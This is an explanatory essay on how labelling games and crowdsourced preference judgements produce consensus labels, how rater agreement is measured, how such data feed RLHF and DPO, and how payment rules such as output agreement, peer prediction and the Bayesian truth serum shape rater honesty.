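# Consensus from Labelling Games and Crowdsourced Preference Judgements, and What It Shows About Preference Data for AI Training

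## What are labelling games and preference judgements?

A labelling game is a game, usually played online, that produces descriptions or opinions of pictures, sounds or texts as a by-product. In the ESP game, two strangers see the same image and score when both type the same word, which then becomes a description of the image. A preference judgement states that one item, such as a photograph or a chatbot answer, is better than another or is the best of a set. Researchers collect both kinds of data in very large numbers, often from people who spend only seconds on each item. They then combine the responses into a consensus label, a single answer or ranking that represents the group's opinion. Developers of search engines and language models use these labels to train and evaluate their systems.

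Games are one way to get people to do this, and *Human Computation*, a 2011 survey of the field by Law and von Ahn, describes two others. On crowdsourcing marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers do small tasks for money. With reCAPTCHA, people who want to reach a web page first prove that they are human by reading words from scanned books that character-recognition software could not read. Game players get entertainment rather than money or access, and the useful data are "a side effect of game play", as *Designing Games With a Purpose* puts it. Anyone who gives a judgement in any of these settings is a rater.

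### Why ask people, and why ask many of them

A machine-learning system improves by adjusting itself to match examples or raise a score, so it needs a source for those examples or that score. In chess, the rules provide one. Nobody has written a formula for a helpful answer or a good photograph of a microphone, though most people can recognise one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set out a way around this problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A person compares two short stretches of the program's behaviour and picks the better one, and the system infers a reward from many such choices. The approach relies on a difference that Lambert (2025) stresses for language models in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

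One person's judgement is rarely enough, partly because raters make mistakes. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Several attributed errors to tiredness or to shortcuts, such as judging the mood of a text from a few keywords. Adding raters can correct for such mistakes. If three raters each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

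Raters also differ in what they want, and rating more carefully won't remove those differences. Someone who types "jaguar" into an image search may want the cat or the car. In *Learning Consensus Opinion*, the paper on the image-search game Picture This, Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin (2009) argue that it may be hard for anyone except the person who typed a query to judge the results accurately. Even an expert has to guess what that person wanted. The researchers' remedy was to sample judgements from a large population resembling the search engine's users. Here the extra raters cover the range of opinion, and a minority answer need not be an error.

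### Facts, qualities and tastes

Whether a minority is mistaken depends on what the question is about. The question "Is there a dog in the picture?" has an answer that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If the dog is half hidden behind a sofa and nine in ten raters miss it, the majority is wrong.

A rater asked "Which picture best fits the query 'microphone'?" is judging a quality that comes in degrees. Some candidates are plainly bad, and a rater can reject a photograph of a strawberry without knowing which picture is best. Bennett and colleagues note that people choose among the rest on focus, composition or artistry. Neither of two good photographs is the correct one. There is still a fact about which photograph most searchers would pick, but it is a fact about people and could be different for a different group.

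Other questions are matters of taste or value, such as which of two chatbot answers is better. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed the results side by side, and contrasted choosing between them with answering who is president of the United States. A poll could establish which poem more people like, but not that everyone else is mistaken. For questions of value, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with a frightened patient, even a perfect poll doesn't settle whose preferences should count.

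Only the dog question has a correct answer independent of opinion. These kinds of question are harder to separate in practice. Harvey and colleagues point out that personal judgement affects even tasks that sound objective, such as identifying the skin tone of someone in a photograph. A comparison of two chatbot answers can also mix all three kinds. For example, one answer might have the right date and the other a kinder tone, but the rater can make only one choice between them.

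### Labels, ratings and preferences

A label, such as "dog", "spam" or "harmful", names something in an item or puts the item in a category. A rating places one item on a scale. Lambert gives a typical scale for chatbot answers, which runs from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). A preference judgement compares two or more items and, taken alone, doesn't give any of them an absolute grade.

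The "chosen" answer in a set of training data may be false, because the rater only had to like it better than the alternative on the screen, which may have been worse. With enough comparisons, a researcher can rank a hundred answers and still not know whether the top one is any good.

Researchers accept this because people seem to be more consistent when comparing than when grading. Two raters can prefer the same picture, but the harsher one may give it a three while the other gives it a four. Bennett and colleagues cite an experiment by Carterette and others in which raters agreed with each other more often on pairwise preferences than on absolute judgements of relevance.

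The forms can also be converted into one another, with some loss of information. A player who picks the best of nine pictures has implicitly preferred it to each of the other eight, so one click yields eight pairwise preferences. Dataset builders turn ratings into preferences by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Many comparison tasks also record how strong a preference is. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, with no option for a tie. According to Lambert, the developers still used only which answer was preferred for training.

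### Measuring agreement

Researchers can sometimes check raters' answers against gold labels, which usually come from experts and are treated as correct. If every item had a gold label, raters wouldn't be needed, so researchers usually check whether raters agree with one another. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer.

Raw agreement misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters are asked whether each picture in a set contains a dog, and each independently says yes at random 90% of the time without looking. On average, both say yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pictures and both say no on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. That figure would look respectable in a published paper, even though the raters' answers contain no information about which pictures have dogs in them.

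Chance-corrected measures are meant to catch this. The commonest is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of yes and no but assigned them at random. For the two raters who never looked, both numbers are 0.82, so kappa is 0. Two raters who each say yes half the time would agree by chance on 50% of items, so 82% agreement gives them a kappa of (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative score. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to expected disagreement. It handles any number of raters, missing answers, and scales on which some disagreements are bigger than others.

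Correcting for chance can reduce kappa to zero even when raters agree on most items. Suppose nearly every picture contains a dog, and two careful raters go through them. One says yes to everything and the other says yes to 95%. They agree on 95% of the pictures, but expected agreement is also 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 95%, so kappa is zero. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that uses social media commentary to track the harms of AI, two raters checked samples from each stage of an automated pipeline and found the vast majority of items correct. Kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one rater gave the same answer throughout, although the two agreed on most items.

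The same study reported a second coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which stayed high, but AC1 can also mislead. For the two raters who say yes at random 90% of the time, AC1 puts expected chance agreement at 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. They actually agree 82% of the time, so they score (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78 despite answering at random. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) gives the general reason. Nobody observes chance agreement directly. It is calculated from an assumption about how raters would have answered without any real agreement, and changing the coefficient changes that assumption. A reader who sees a kappa near zero or an AC1 near 0.8 therefore needs to know how common each answer was before interpreting the score.

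Even a well-chosen coefficient measures only agreement. Raters who all mistake a wolf for a dog in a photograph agree perfectly. Harvey and colleagues call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence that labels are valid, since raters can share a misreading of the instructions or a flawed assumption about the concept. Several of the researchers they interviewed knew this but still sought high agreement because they felt that outsiders would not otherwise accept their data.

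### From preferences to a language model

Preference judgements have become important to AI mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard method. The researchers started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to continue text, and first trained it further on example answers that people had written. Forty contractors who had done well on a screening test then ranked different answers by the model to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in a way that predicted which ones the raters preferred. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer is preferred to another depends on the difference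 between their scores. Finally, the language model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

In RLHF the algorithm usually also penalises the language model for drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept that constraint but showed that developers can do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, works on the preference pairs directly. For each pair it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the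 rejected one, and it makes the largest adjustments where the model has the pair the wrong way round. A score is still there, but implicitly. For answer $y$ to prompt $x$ it is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which measures how much likelier the answer has become under the trained model $\pi$ than under the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. Both RLHF and DPO take the recorded choices as given. If raters picked the longer answer because it looked more thorough, then length is part of what the model learns to produce.

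As of 2026, preference training is one of several training stages. In mathematics and other fields where a program can check the answer, developers also train models on the results of those checks, leaving human comparisons for questions a program can't check, most of which are closer to matters of taste. Language models now also supply many of the preferences, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

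Developers seldom say what raters' choices are meant to represent. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may be extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them. They may be giving evidence, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may have some authority, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how the system should behave. High agreement is reassuring if raters are standing in for the designers or reporting facts, but Coyne argues that there is no reason to expect it if they are representing a divided public. Ouyang and colleagues described their model as fitted to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

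Software can compute a single winner from any set of clicks, even clicks from people who never looked at the pictures. When does combining judgements recover something real?

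## How do labelling games produce labels, and how accurate are they?

In the ESP game, a word becomes a label as soon as two people agree on it. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), von Ahn and Dabbish explain why they expected two people to be enough and report three tests of the labels.

### A round of the ESP game

Every 30 seconds, the game's server pairs the waiting players at random and gives each pair 15 images and two and a half minutes. Partners don't know who they are playing with and can't exchange messages. Both see the same image and type as many words as they like, without seeing what the other types. Once both have entered the same word, they score points and move on to the next image. If one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", and the other types "handbag" and then "purse", they match on "purse". Matching on all 15 images earns a large bonus. A pair can skip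 an image only if both players click "pass".

Players are told only to "think like each other" and type the same string. Since the image is the one thing that two strangers have in common, the easiest way to match is to type something related to it. A match on an unusual word like "leash" is therefore good evidence that both players saw a leash, while a match on "man" is weaker evidence because a player in a hurry might try that word on any picture.

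The matched word then becomes a taboo word for that image. Later pairs can't type it, its singular or plural, or a phrase that contains it. Von Ahn and Dabbish found that the first words players agree on are often very general, so blocking those words pushes later pairs towards more specific ones and gives each image several labels. When pairs keep passing on an image, the server retires it for a few months. The game could also require several pairs to agree on a word before it became a label, but the designers set that number to one.

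The game can run with only one player online. The server replays someone's guesses from an earlier game, with the original timing, and the live player tries to match them. If the player matches the word that ended the earlier round, the designers can be more confident in that label. A match on any other recorded guess produces a new label. Recordings also protect against collusion. If players agreed on a website to type "a" for every image, the average time to a match would fall sharply, and the designers could then pair people with recordings of honest games.

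Between 9 August and 10 December 2003, 13,630 people played the game and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, or about four labels per image. Each pair produced an average of 3.89 labels a minute. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that, at that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock could within 31 days give one label to each of the 425 million images Google then indexed. Google later licensed the game and, as the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reported, called its version Google Image Labeler.

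### Three checks on the labels

Von Ahn and Dabbish first checked how well the labels worked for search. They drew ten labels at random from those attached to more than eight images, including "car", "stamp", "smiling" and "Witherspoon" (the actress Reese Witherspoon), and looked at the images each label retrieved. Every image fitted its label. This check measures precision, the share of retrieved images that are right. It can't detect pictures of cars that no pair ever labelled "car". The paper also doesn't mention any outside raters who judged the fit.

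For the second check, 15 people aged 20 to 25 who hadn't played during the trial each typed the six words that best described each of 20 images. For every image, at least five of the game's six labels also appeared on somebody's list. This is a lenient test, because 15 people typing six words each can produce up to 90 different words for an image, and a label had to match only one of them. The reverse comparison is more convincing. For all 20 images, the three words participants typed most often were among the game's labels.

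In the third check, another 15 people of the same age saw 20 images, each with the first six labels that players had agreed on. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six labels (85%) to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and they thought 0.1 (1.7%) had nothing to do with the image. The other 13% or so were presumably relevant but not worth mentioning. The error rate is low, but across the whole trial it would amount to more than 20,000 irrelevant labels.

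The images in the second and third checks came from the first 1,023 to collect more than five labels, while the average image in the trial had about four. Each label required a pair of players to agree, so blurred or puzzling pictures, on which players kept passing, had little chance of being included. The checks are therefore good evidence that the game produces accurate labels for pictures that people find easy to describe, but much weaker evidence about other pictures.

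### Accurate labels that add little

The paper's example image from the third check has the labels "dog", "leash", "German", "Shepard", "standing" and "canine". A rater who sees all six together would find little wrong except the spelling of "Shepard". But a search engine uses each label separately, so "German" would return this dog to someone looking for pictures of German people. "Canine" is correct but adds almost nothing to "dog".

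Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, showed how predictable such labels are by writing a program that plays the game without looking at the image. The program uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each word is to be the next label, given the labels already assigned. If "sky" is taboo, for example, "clouds" is a good guess. The human partner can still see the picture, so a word the two agree on may well be accurate. But a label that software can predict from the existing ones adds little information.

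The scoring rule encourages this, since the safest word to type is one that anybody might think of. In their survey, Law and von Ahn describe several attempted remedies. Google Image Labeler gave more points for more specific labels, and the game KissKissBan added a third player who tries to block the other two by typing the obvious words first. They conclude that neither taboo words nor higher scores for specific labels fully solved the problem. Taboo words also make players think of related words.

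Restrictions can also make labels worse. In Categorilla, players name something that fits a description, such as "things that fly", and their answer has to begin with a given letter. Nobody had checked that an answer existed for each letter, so players often typed nonsense.

### Games without matching words

In the ESP game, two players get the same input and score when they produce the same output, a rule researchers call output agreement. A game with this rule can only collect answers that two strangers are likely to give independently. Other games reward players for communicating and collect their messages.

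*Peekaboom* (von Ahn, Liu and Blum, 2006) describes a game for finding where an object is in an image, which a matching word doesn't show. One player, Boom, sees an image and a word that ESP players had agreed on for it. The other, Peek, starts with a blank screen. Each time Boom clicks, a circle of the image with a 20-pixel radius appears on Peek's screen, and both players score when Peek guesses the word. If the image contains a car and a dog and the word is "dog", Boom's best strategy is to reveal the dog. This is an inversion game, because one player has to work out from the other's clues what the other was given. It also tests the ESP labels, because if many pairs of players skip an image and its word, the word probably doesn't suit the image.

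In August 2005, 14,153 people completed 1,122,998 successful rounds. To turn clicks into locations, the researchers kept the pixels that at least two players had revealed and drew a box around each cluster. They compared these boxes with ones volunteers had drawn by hand, for 50 images in which the word referred to a single object. They measured overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The average score was 0.754 and the lowest was 0.552.

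It is hard to tell how good 0.754 is without a human benchmark. Four volunteers had drawn a box on every image, so the researchers could have measured how well the volunteers agreed with one another, but they reported only the comparison with the game. If two volunteers typically overlap by 0.8, the game is nearly as good as a person, but if they overlap by 0.95, it is clearly worse. Some mismatch is also to be expected, because Boom scores by making the object recognisable. A dog's face is usually enough for that, while a volunteer draws the box around the whole dog.

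The researchers also tested how accurately players point at objects. Boom can right-click on a spot to make ripples appear there on Peek's screen, for example to indicate an elephant's trunk and not the whole elephant. The researchers picked one of these clicks at random from each of 50 images, and three volunteers all judged that every click was inside the object. The better result isn't surprising, because pointing at an object is easier than outlining it.

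Law and von Ahn, in *Input-Agreement* (2009), tried another design after output agreement failed for sound. In an early version of their game TagATune, two players heard the same clip and tried to type the same description. They passed on 36% of clips. Players often used different words for the same thing, such as "cars on a street" and "traffic", which counted as a failure under output agreement.

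In the released version, each player hears a clip and types descriptions that the partner can see. The two clips may be the same or different, and the players score only if both work out which. This rule, called input agreement, gives each player a reason to describe the clip accurately. The share of passes fell to 0.5%. Both players were right in 80% of the rounds in which both voted, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. In seven months, 14,224 players described 30,237 clips.

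To check the descriptions, Law and von Ahn recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 80 who spent long enough on the task to have listened to all 20 clips. The workers answered nearly the same questions as the raters in the ESP game's third check. They would have used 78% of the descriptions that at least two players gave for a clip, and thought 17% had nothing to do with the clip. For descriptions that players entered only once, the figures were 52% and 37%.

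Unlike the ESP study, this one measured the effect of agreement. Descriptions that two players had given were considerably better, but about half of the others were also useful, and a rule that keeps only matches would discard those. Law and von Ahn attribute most of the 17% to leftovers from the players' conversation, such as "same" and "yes", which they deliberately left in and which are easy to filter out. They don't explain the 37%.

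Communication can also let players score without providing the data researchers want. In Verbosity, an inversion game meant to collect common-sense facts, one player describes a secret word so the other can guess it. A helpful clue for "crown" is that it is a kind of hat. Law and von Ahn report in their survey that some players gave clues like "it has three letters" or "it sounds like king". Those clues help the partner and may be true, but they aren't common-sense facts, so the researchers had to filter them out.

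### Guessing what a partner will like

Matchin applies output agreement to preferences. Two players see the same two pictures, and each clicks on the one they think the other prefers. They score if they choose the same one. According to Dr. Dobb's, the aim was to let image searches rank pictures by how good they look. Janssens's *Ranking Images on Semantic Attributes using Human Computation* explains that when both players choose the same picture, the game counts it as the more beautiful of the two. TrueSkill, a system for rating game players, then ranks the pictures as if each had won or lost a match. Picture This uses a similar rule to find the pictures that best fit a search query.

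Asking players to predict their partner's choice, rather than state their own preference, can correctly identify the more popular picture but exaggerate its lead. Suppose 60% of players prefer picture A to picture B, and everyone ignores the instructions and clicks on their own favourite. Two random players will both choose A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds and both choose B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The other 48% of rounds have no winner, so A wins 36 of every 52 decided rounds, or 69%. If everyone instead knows which picture is more popular and clicks on it to score, A wins every round, even though 40% of players prefer B.

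The order can be wrong too. If most people prefer B but believe that others like A, players who follow the instructions will choose A. The ranking then reflects what people think is popular, and adding more players with the same belief won't correct it.

Players' own tastes or backgrounds seem to affect their choices. Matchin's designers could predict a player's gender with high probability from choices on a specially selected set of pictures. This would have been impossible if everyone had made the same guess about a random stranger. Either players were partly choosing what they liked themselves, or men and women had different ideas of what a stranger would like. Matchin's data therefore mixes preference and prediction in unknown proportions.

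Janssens had 21 people in a classroom rank pictures without partners, four at a time, on named qualities more specific than appeal. Software combined the results into one ranking of 50 pictures for each quality. Janssens then measured how closely the individual rankings followed the combined one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings would average 0.21.

The agreement score was 0.75 for how positive a facial expression looked and 0.51 for how popular a celebrity was. Afterwards, participants discussed whether "popular" meant well liked or well known, so some of the disagreement was about what the question meant. The smoothness of a material, which is nearly a factual question, scored 0.59, below the 0.63 for how threatening a surveillance image looked. People can agree more about an impression than about a physical property, so high agreement isn't a reliable sign that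 a question has a factual answer.

### Comparing players with professionals

Most of these checks compared players with volunteers or crowdworkers. *Thumbs-Up* (Dasdan, Drome and Kolay, 2009) compared them with professional judges who graded the same web pages. In the game, two players see a search query and pictures of two web pages, and score if they pick the same page as more relevant. In one week, 52 Yahoo web search engineers played 1,223 games on 20 queries, each with five results taken from major search engines.

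To score a ranking, the researchers used a standard measure called discounted cumulative gain, which for a single query is

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{g(r)}{\log_2(1+r)}$$

Here $g(r)$ is the professional grade of the page in position $r$, and $k$ is the number of pages. The divisor grows with $r$, so a good page counts for more near the top. Ordering the pages by their professional grades gives the highest possible score. The two best ways of combining the players' choices scored within 1% of that maximum and up to 8% higher than a major search engine's ranking.

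The result is less impressive than it sounds. One of those two methods weighted each choice by the change in gain from putting one page ahead of another, and the paper defines gain as the professional judges' grade. If the weights came from those grades, the method was using the answers it would be tested on. Two other methods used only the players' choices. The better of them only roughly equalled the search engine, about 8% below the professionals' ranking.

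A score 8% below the maximum may also be quite poor, because even a bad order scores well when there are only five pages and a search engine has already placed them all near the top. If the grades were 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, for example, the worst possible order would score 80% of the maximum and a random order would average 91%. Dasdan and colleagues don't report a score for random orders. Their study shows that search engineers enjoyed the game enough to play it, but it is weak evidence that players can replace professional judges.

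A larger study with a random baseline would give stronger evidence of accuracy, but how much stronger depends on the question. If players and experts agree on which pictures contain dogs, the players are very probably accurate on pictures like those in the test, though both groups could still make the same mistake. For some tasks, a calculation can replace the expert's judgement. In FoldIt, which Law and von Ahn include in their survey, players fold protein structures to minimise their total energy, which software can calculate without relying on anyone's opinion.

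Relevance to a search query is less clear-cut. If the players and a professional judge interpret an ambiguous query like "jaguar" differently, the players may be closer to what most searchers want. Experts also have no special authority over which pictures appeal to the public, so Matchin's ranking could be wrong about public taste even if photography critics agreed with every position in it. A better test would be to ask new people from the intended audience which pictures they themselves prefer, with no partner to match and no points to win.

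## Does paying people for agreement make them honest?

Suppose 80% of players think picture X is the best match for a search query and 20% prefer picture Y. A player who prefers Y will match an honest partner 20% of the time by choosing Y and 80% of the time by choosing X. Picture This awards as many points for a match as there are pictures on the screen, so with five pictures this player averages one point per round by answering honestly and four by choosing X. As with Matchin, X gets every vote if all the players know the split and play for points.

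Bennett and colleagues nevertheless argue that Picture This encourages players to give their actual opinion, because that is a good way to reach agreement. This is true of players who prefer X. For those who prefer Y, it depends on what they know about other people's preferences. A player who knows nothing about them can only go on their own reaction. If they start out thinking that every split between X and Y is equally likely, preferring Y should raise their estimate of Y's support to two-thirds. That estimate is wrong in this case, but it makes the honest choice seem more likely to produce agreement.

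Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) state the general condition in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*: output agreement rewards honesty if, whatever answer a rater holds, their partner is more likely to hold that answer than any other. A rater who knows their taste is unusual doesn't meet this condition.

Picture This gives players several ways to learn which pictures are popular. It reveals the partner's choice after each round, and regular players could see the same query many times because the data came from only 427 queries with 50 candidate pictures each. When no human partner is available, a robot chooses pictures according to how often earlier players picked them, so a player has to guess which picture is popular to match it. The designers' argument is therefore most convincing for new players and for queries with one obviously best picture. It is weakest for queries like "jaguar",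 where a large minority may know that it is a minority, and these are also the queries for which the designers most needed a large and varied crowd.

### Why players type the obvious word

In the ESP game, players can score without lying, but the safest words to type are the obvious ones. Jain and Parkes (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose*, modelled this as a choice in two steps. A player first chooses whether to think only of the most common words for the picture (low effort) or to draw on all the words that fit it (high effort). The player then decides what order to type those words in. If one player types "dog" and then "leash", and the other types "tree" and then "dog", they match on "dog" at the second word.

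The researchers first assumed that players want to match as early as possible and don't care which word they match on. Suppose three words fit a picture, "dog", "grass" and "leash", and they come to mind in the ratio 5:3:2. Each player thinks of two. If both make a low effort, both think of "dog" and "grass", type "dog" first and match at once. If one player makes a high effort instead, that player will fail to think of "dog" about 16% of the time, and the extra effort will delay the match until the second word.

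Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, proved that low effort, with the most common words typed first, is an equilibrium for any set of word frequencies, unless all words are equally common. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Low effort is the best reply even to a partner who makes a high effort. The 2008 model doesn't penalize effort, so the result doesn't depend on players being lazy.

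Robertson and colleagues' data fit this prediction. They measured how surprising each word was, given the taboo words already on the image, as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability their statistical model gave the word. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. The first word players typed averaged 8.7 bits and words from the fifth onwards averaged 11.7, so players did start with the obvious ones. The program that played without seeing the image found a match on 69% of images, and on 81% of those that already had a taboo word. Many labels were near-duplicates. For example, 81% of the images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man". Colours made up more than a tenth of all taboo words.

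If rare words earn more points and players care only about matching on the rarest word they can, typing rare words first becomes an equilibrium and typing common words first becomes a losing strategy. For high effort to be an equilibrium too, Jain and Parkes also assume that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is at most half as frequent as the first, the third at most a third as frequent, and so on. The points must also rise by a fixed amount from each word to the next rarer one, or at least double. To set such points, a designer would need the full list of relevant words, which the game is supposed to produce. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and correcting them as more people play.

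Google's version of the game awarded between 50 and 150 points depending on the label, but the differences were too small to matter much. When Robertson and colleagues had their program play once to maximize matches and once to maximize points, it chose the same first word in 95% of cases. They proposed awarding $-\log_2 p$ points instead, where $p$ is the probability the model gives a word based on the taboo words. If "sunset" and "sky" are taboo, the model might give "red" a probability of 1/4 and "lighthouse" 1/256, so a match on "red" would score 2 points and a match on "lighthouse" 8. If the picture plainly shows a lighthouse and half of all partners would type "lighthouse", that word scores 4 points on average, while "red" scores only 1.6 even if 80% of partners would type it. An expert's word that almost no partner would think of still scores close to nothing on average.

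Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, proved that this limit applies to output agreement in general. The rule can elicit only what is common knowledge among the players, meaning what they all know, know that the others know, and so on. If one player can tell an oak from a beech and the other can only tell a tree from a bush, the game can elicit "tree" but not "oak". That is adequate for many labelling tasks, where nearly anyone could answer the question.

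### Paying for more than a match

Waggoner and Chen also proved that no payment rule can guarantee honest answers from every possible group of raters when nobody can check the answers. The designer has to know or assume something about how the raters' information is related. Three well-known rules each depend on a different assumption about that relationship.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced a rule called peer prediction. In its example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably low quality, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A rule that paid buyers for matching the next buyer's report would therefore give this buyer a reason to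 report a good experience.

Peer prediction treats each report as a forecast. The system works out how likely each possible report from another rater is, given what this rater reported, and pays according to how well that forecast turns out. With a logarithmic score, rater $i$ earns

$$\ln g(r_j \mid r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the rater's own report, $r_j$ is the other rater's, and $g$ is the probability of the second given the first. The scores are negative, but the system can add a constant to make them payments. If the unlucky buyer reports a bad experience, the system forecasts a 54% chance of a good report next, which is correct. The expected score is 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69. If the buyer claims a good experience, the system forecasts 71%, which is too high, and the expected score falls to 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75. Honesty now pays best, and the buyer doesn't have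 to do any of this arithmetic.

The system must know the probabilities in advance, and each rater must expect the others to be honest. If everyone reports a good experience regardless of what happened, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, much better than the −0.63 that honest raters would average, and no single rater can gain by reporting something else. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proposes choosing the scoring rule carefully and punishing groups whose members all give the same report.

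Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the designer to know any probabilities. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer $k$ scores

$$\ln \frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted. The rule thus rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

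The rule relies on people tending to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the example with two pictures, suppose those who prefer X predict that 15% will choose Y, and those who prefer Y predict 30%. The geometric mean of everyone's predictions is about 17.2%. Since 20% actually choose Y, those who choose it each score ln(0.20/0.172) = 0.15, while those who choose X score slightly below zero. The minority now gains by being honest. The proof assumes a large group of people whose predictions differ only because their own opinions do. If everybody already knows that the split is 80 to 20, their predictions are exactly right and both answers score zero, so nobody has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

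Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule (2013) asks for no predictions but needs each rater to judge several items. It pays for agreement on the same item and subtracts agreement across unrelated items. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, a rater whose answer to item $j$ is $a_j$ scores

$$\mathbf{1}[a_j = b_j] - \mathbf{1}[a_j = b_k]$$

where $b_j$ and $b_k$ are a partner's answers to that item and to a different one, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

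Suppose two raters check comments for harmful content, and each labels 80% of them "fine". They both say "fine" to 68% of the comments, both say "harmful" to 8%, and disagree on 24%. Under output agreement, an honest rater matches an honest partner 76% of the time, but a rater who says "fine" to everything without reading matches that partner 80% of the time. The multi-task rule subtracts how often the two raters' answers to unrelated comments would agree. For the rater who doesn't read, that is also 80%, so they earn 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. For two honest raters, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so an honest rater earns 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08. This payment is observed agreement minus expected agreement, the numerator of Cohen's kappa.

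The multi-task rule stops people from giving the same answer every time, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two pictures. Suppose raters compare pairs of chatbot answers, placed left and right at random so each side wins half the time overall. For one pair, a rater prefers the right-hand answer but knows that 80% of people prefer the left. Answering honestly earns 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 on average, and following the majority earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The proof that honesty pays doesn't apply to this rater, because it assumes that raters know nothing about an item beyond their own reaction to it.

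### What people do when researchers pay them this way

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues reported the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played children collecting sweets at Halloween. The children visit one of two kinds of house, A or B, without knowing which. House A gives out M&M's 20% of the time and house B 70% of the time, and the other sweets are gummy bears. Each child privately gets one sweet. A clown then asks what it was and pays each child based on what that child and the others claim. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds, and after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed.

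Under the first payment rule, honesty was an equilibrium that paid an average of $0.91 a round, but each player would earn $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. By the end, players were doing that in about 46% of games and had settled on honesty in only about 5%. The second rule was output agreement, which paid $1.50 for a match and $0.10 otherwise. A player's own sweet was always the one another player was most likely to have, so this rule met the condition for rewarding honesty. Even so, fewer than 4% of games settled on honesty, while in 36% the players settled on always claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. In the exit survey, players said they had done this deliberately.

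Gao and colleagues then tried to take away the benefit of lying together. One rule removed the equilibria in which all four players make the same claim. Another paid each player $0.15 if everyone agreed and an average of $0.50 if everyone was honest. Both rules largely stopped players from all making the same claim, but no game settled on honesty under either. More than half the players under the first rule answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what it rewarded.

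In the last version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. The researchers suggest that honesty was the easiest thing to do when lying brought no benefit. The result is strong evidence that people can find a profitable way to coordinate without talking to each other, but weaker evidence that flat pay is best for labelling, because looking at a sweet takes almost no effort. Someone comparing two long chatbot answers can save several minutes by clicking at random, and a flat fee doesn't discourage that.

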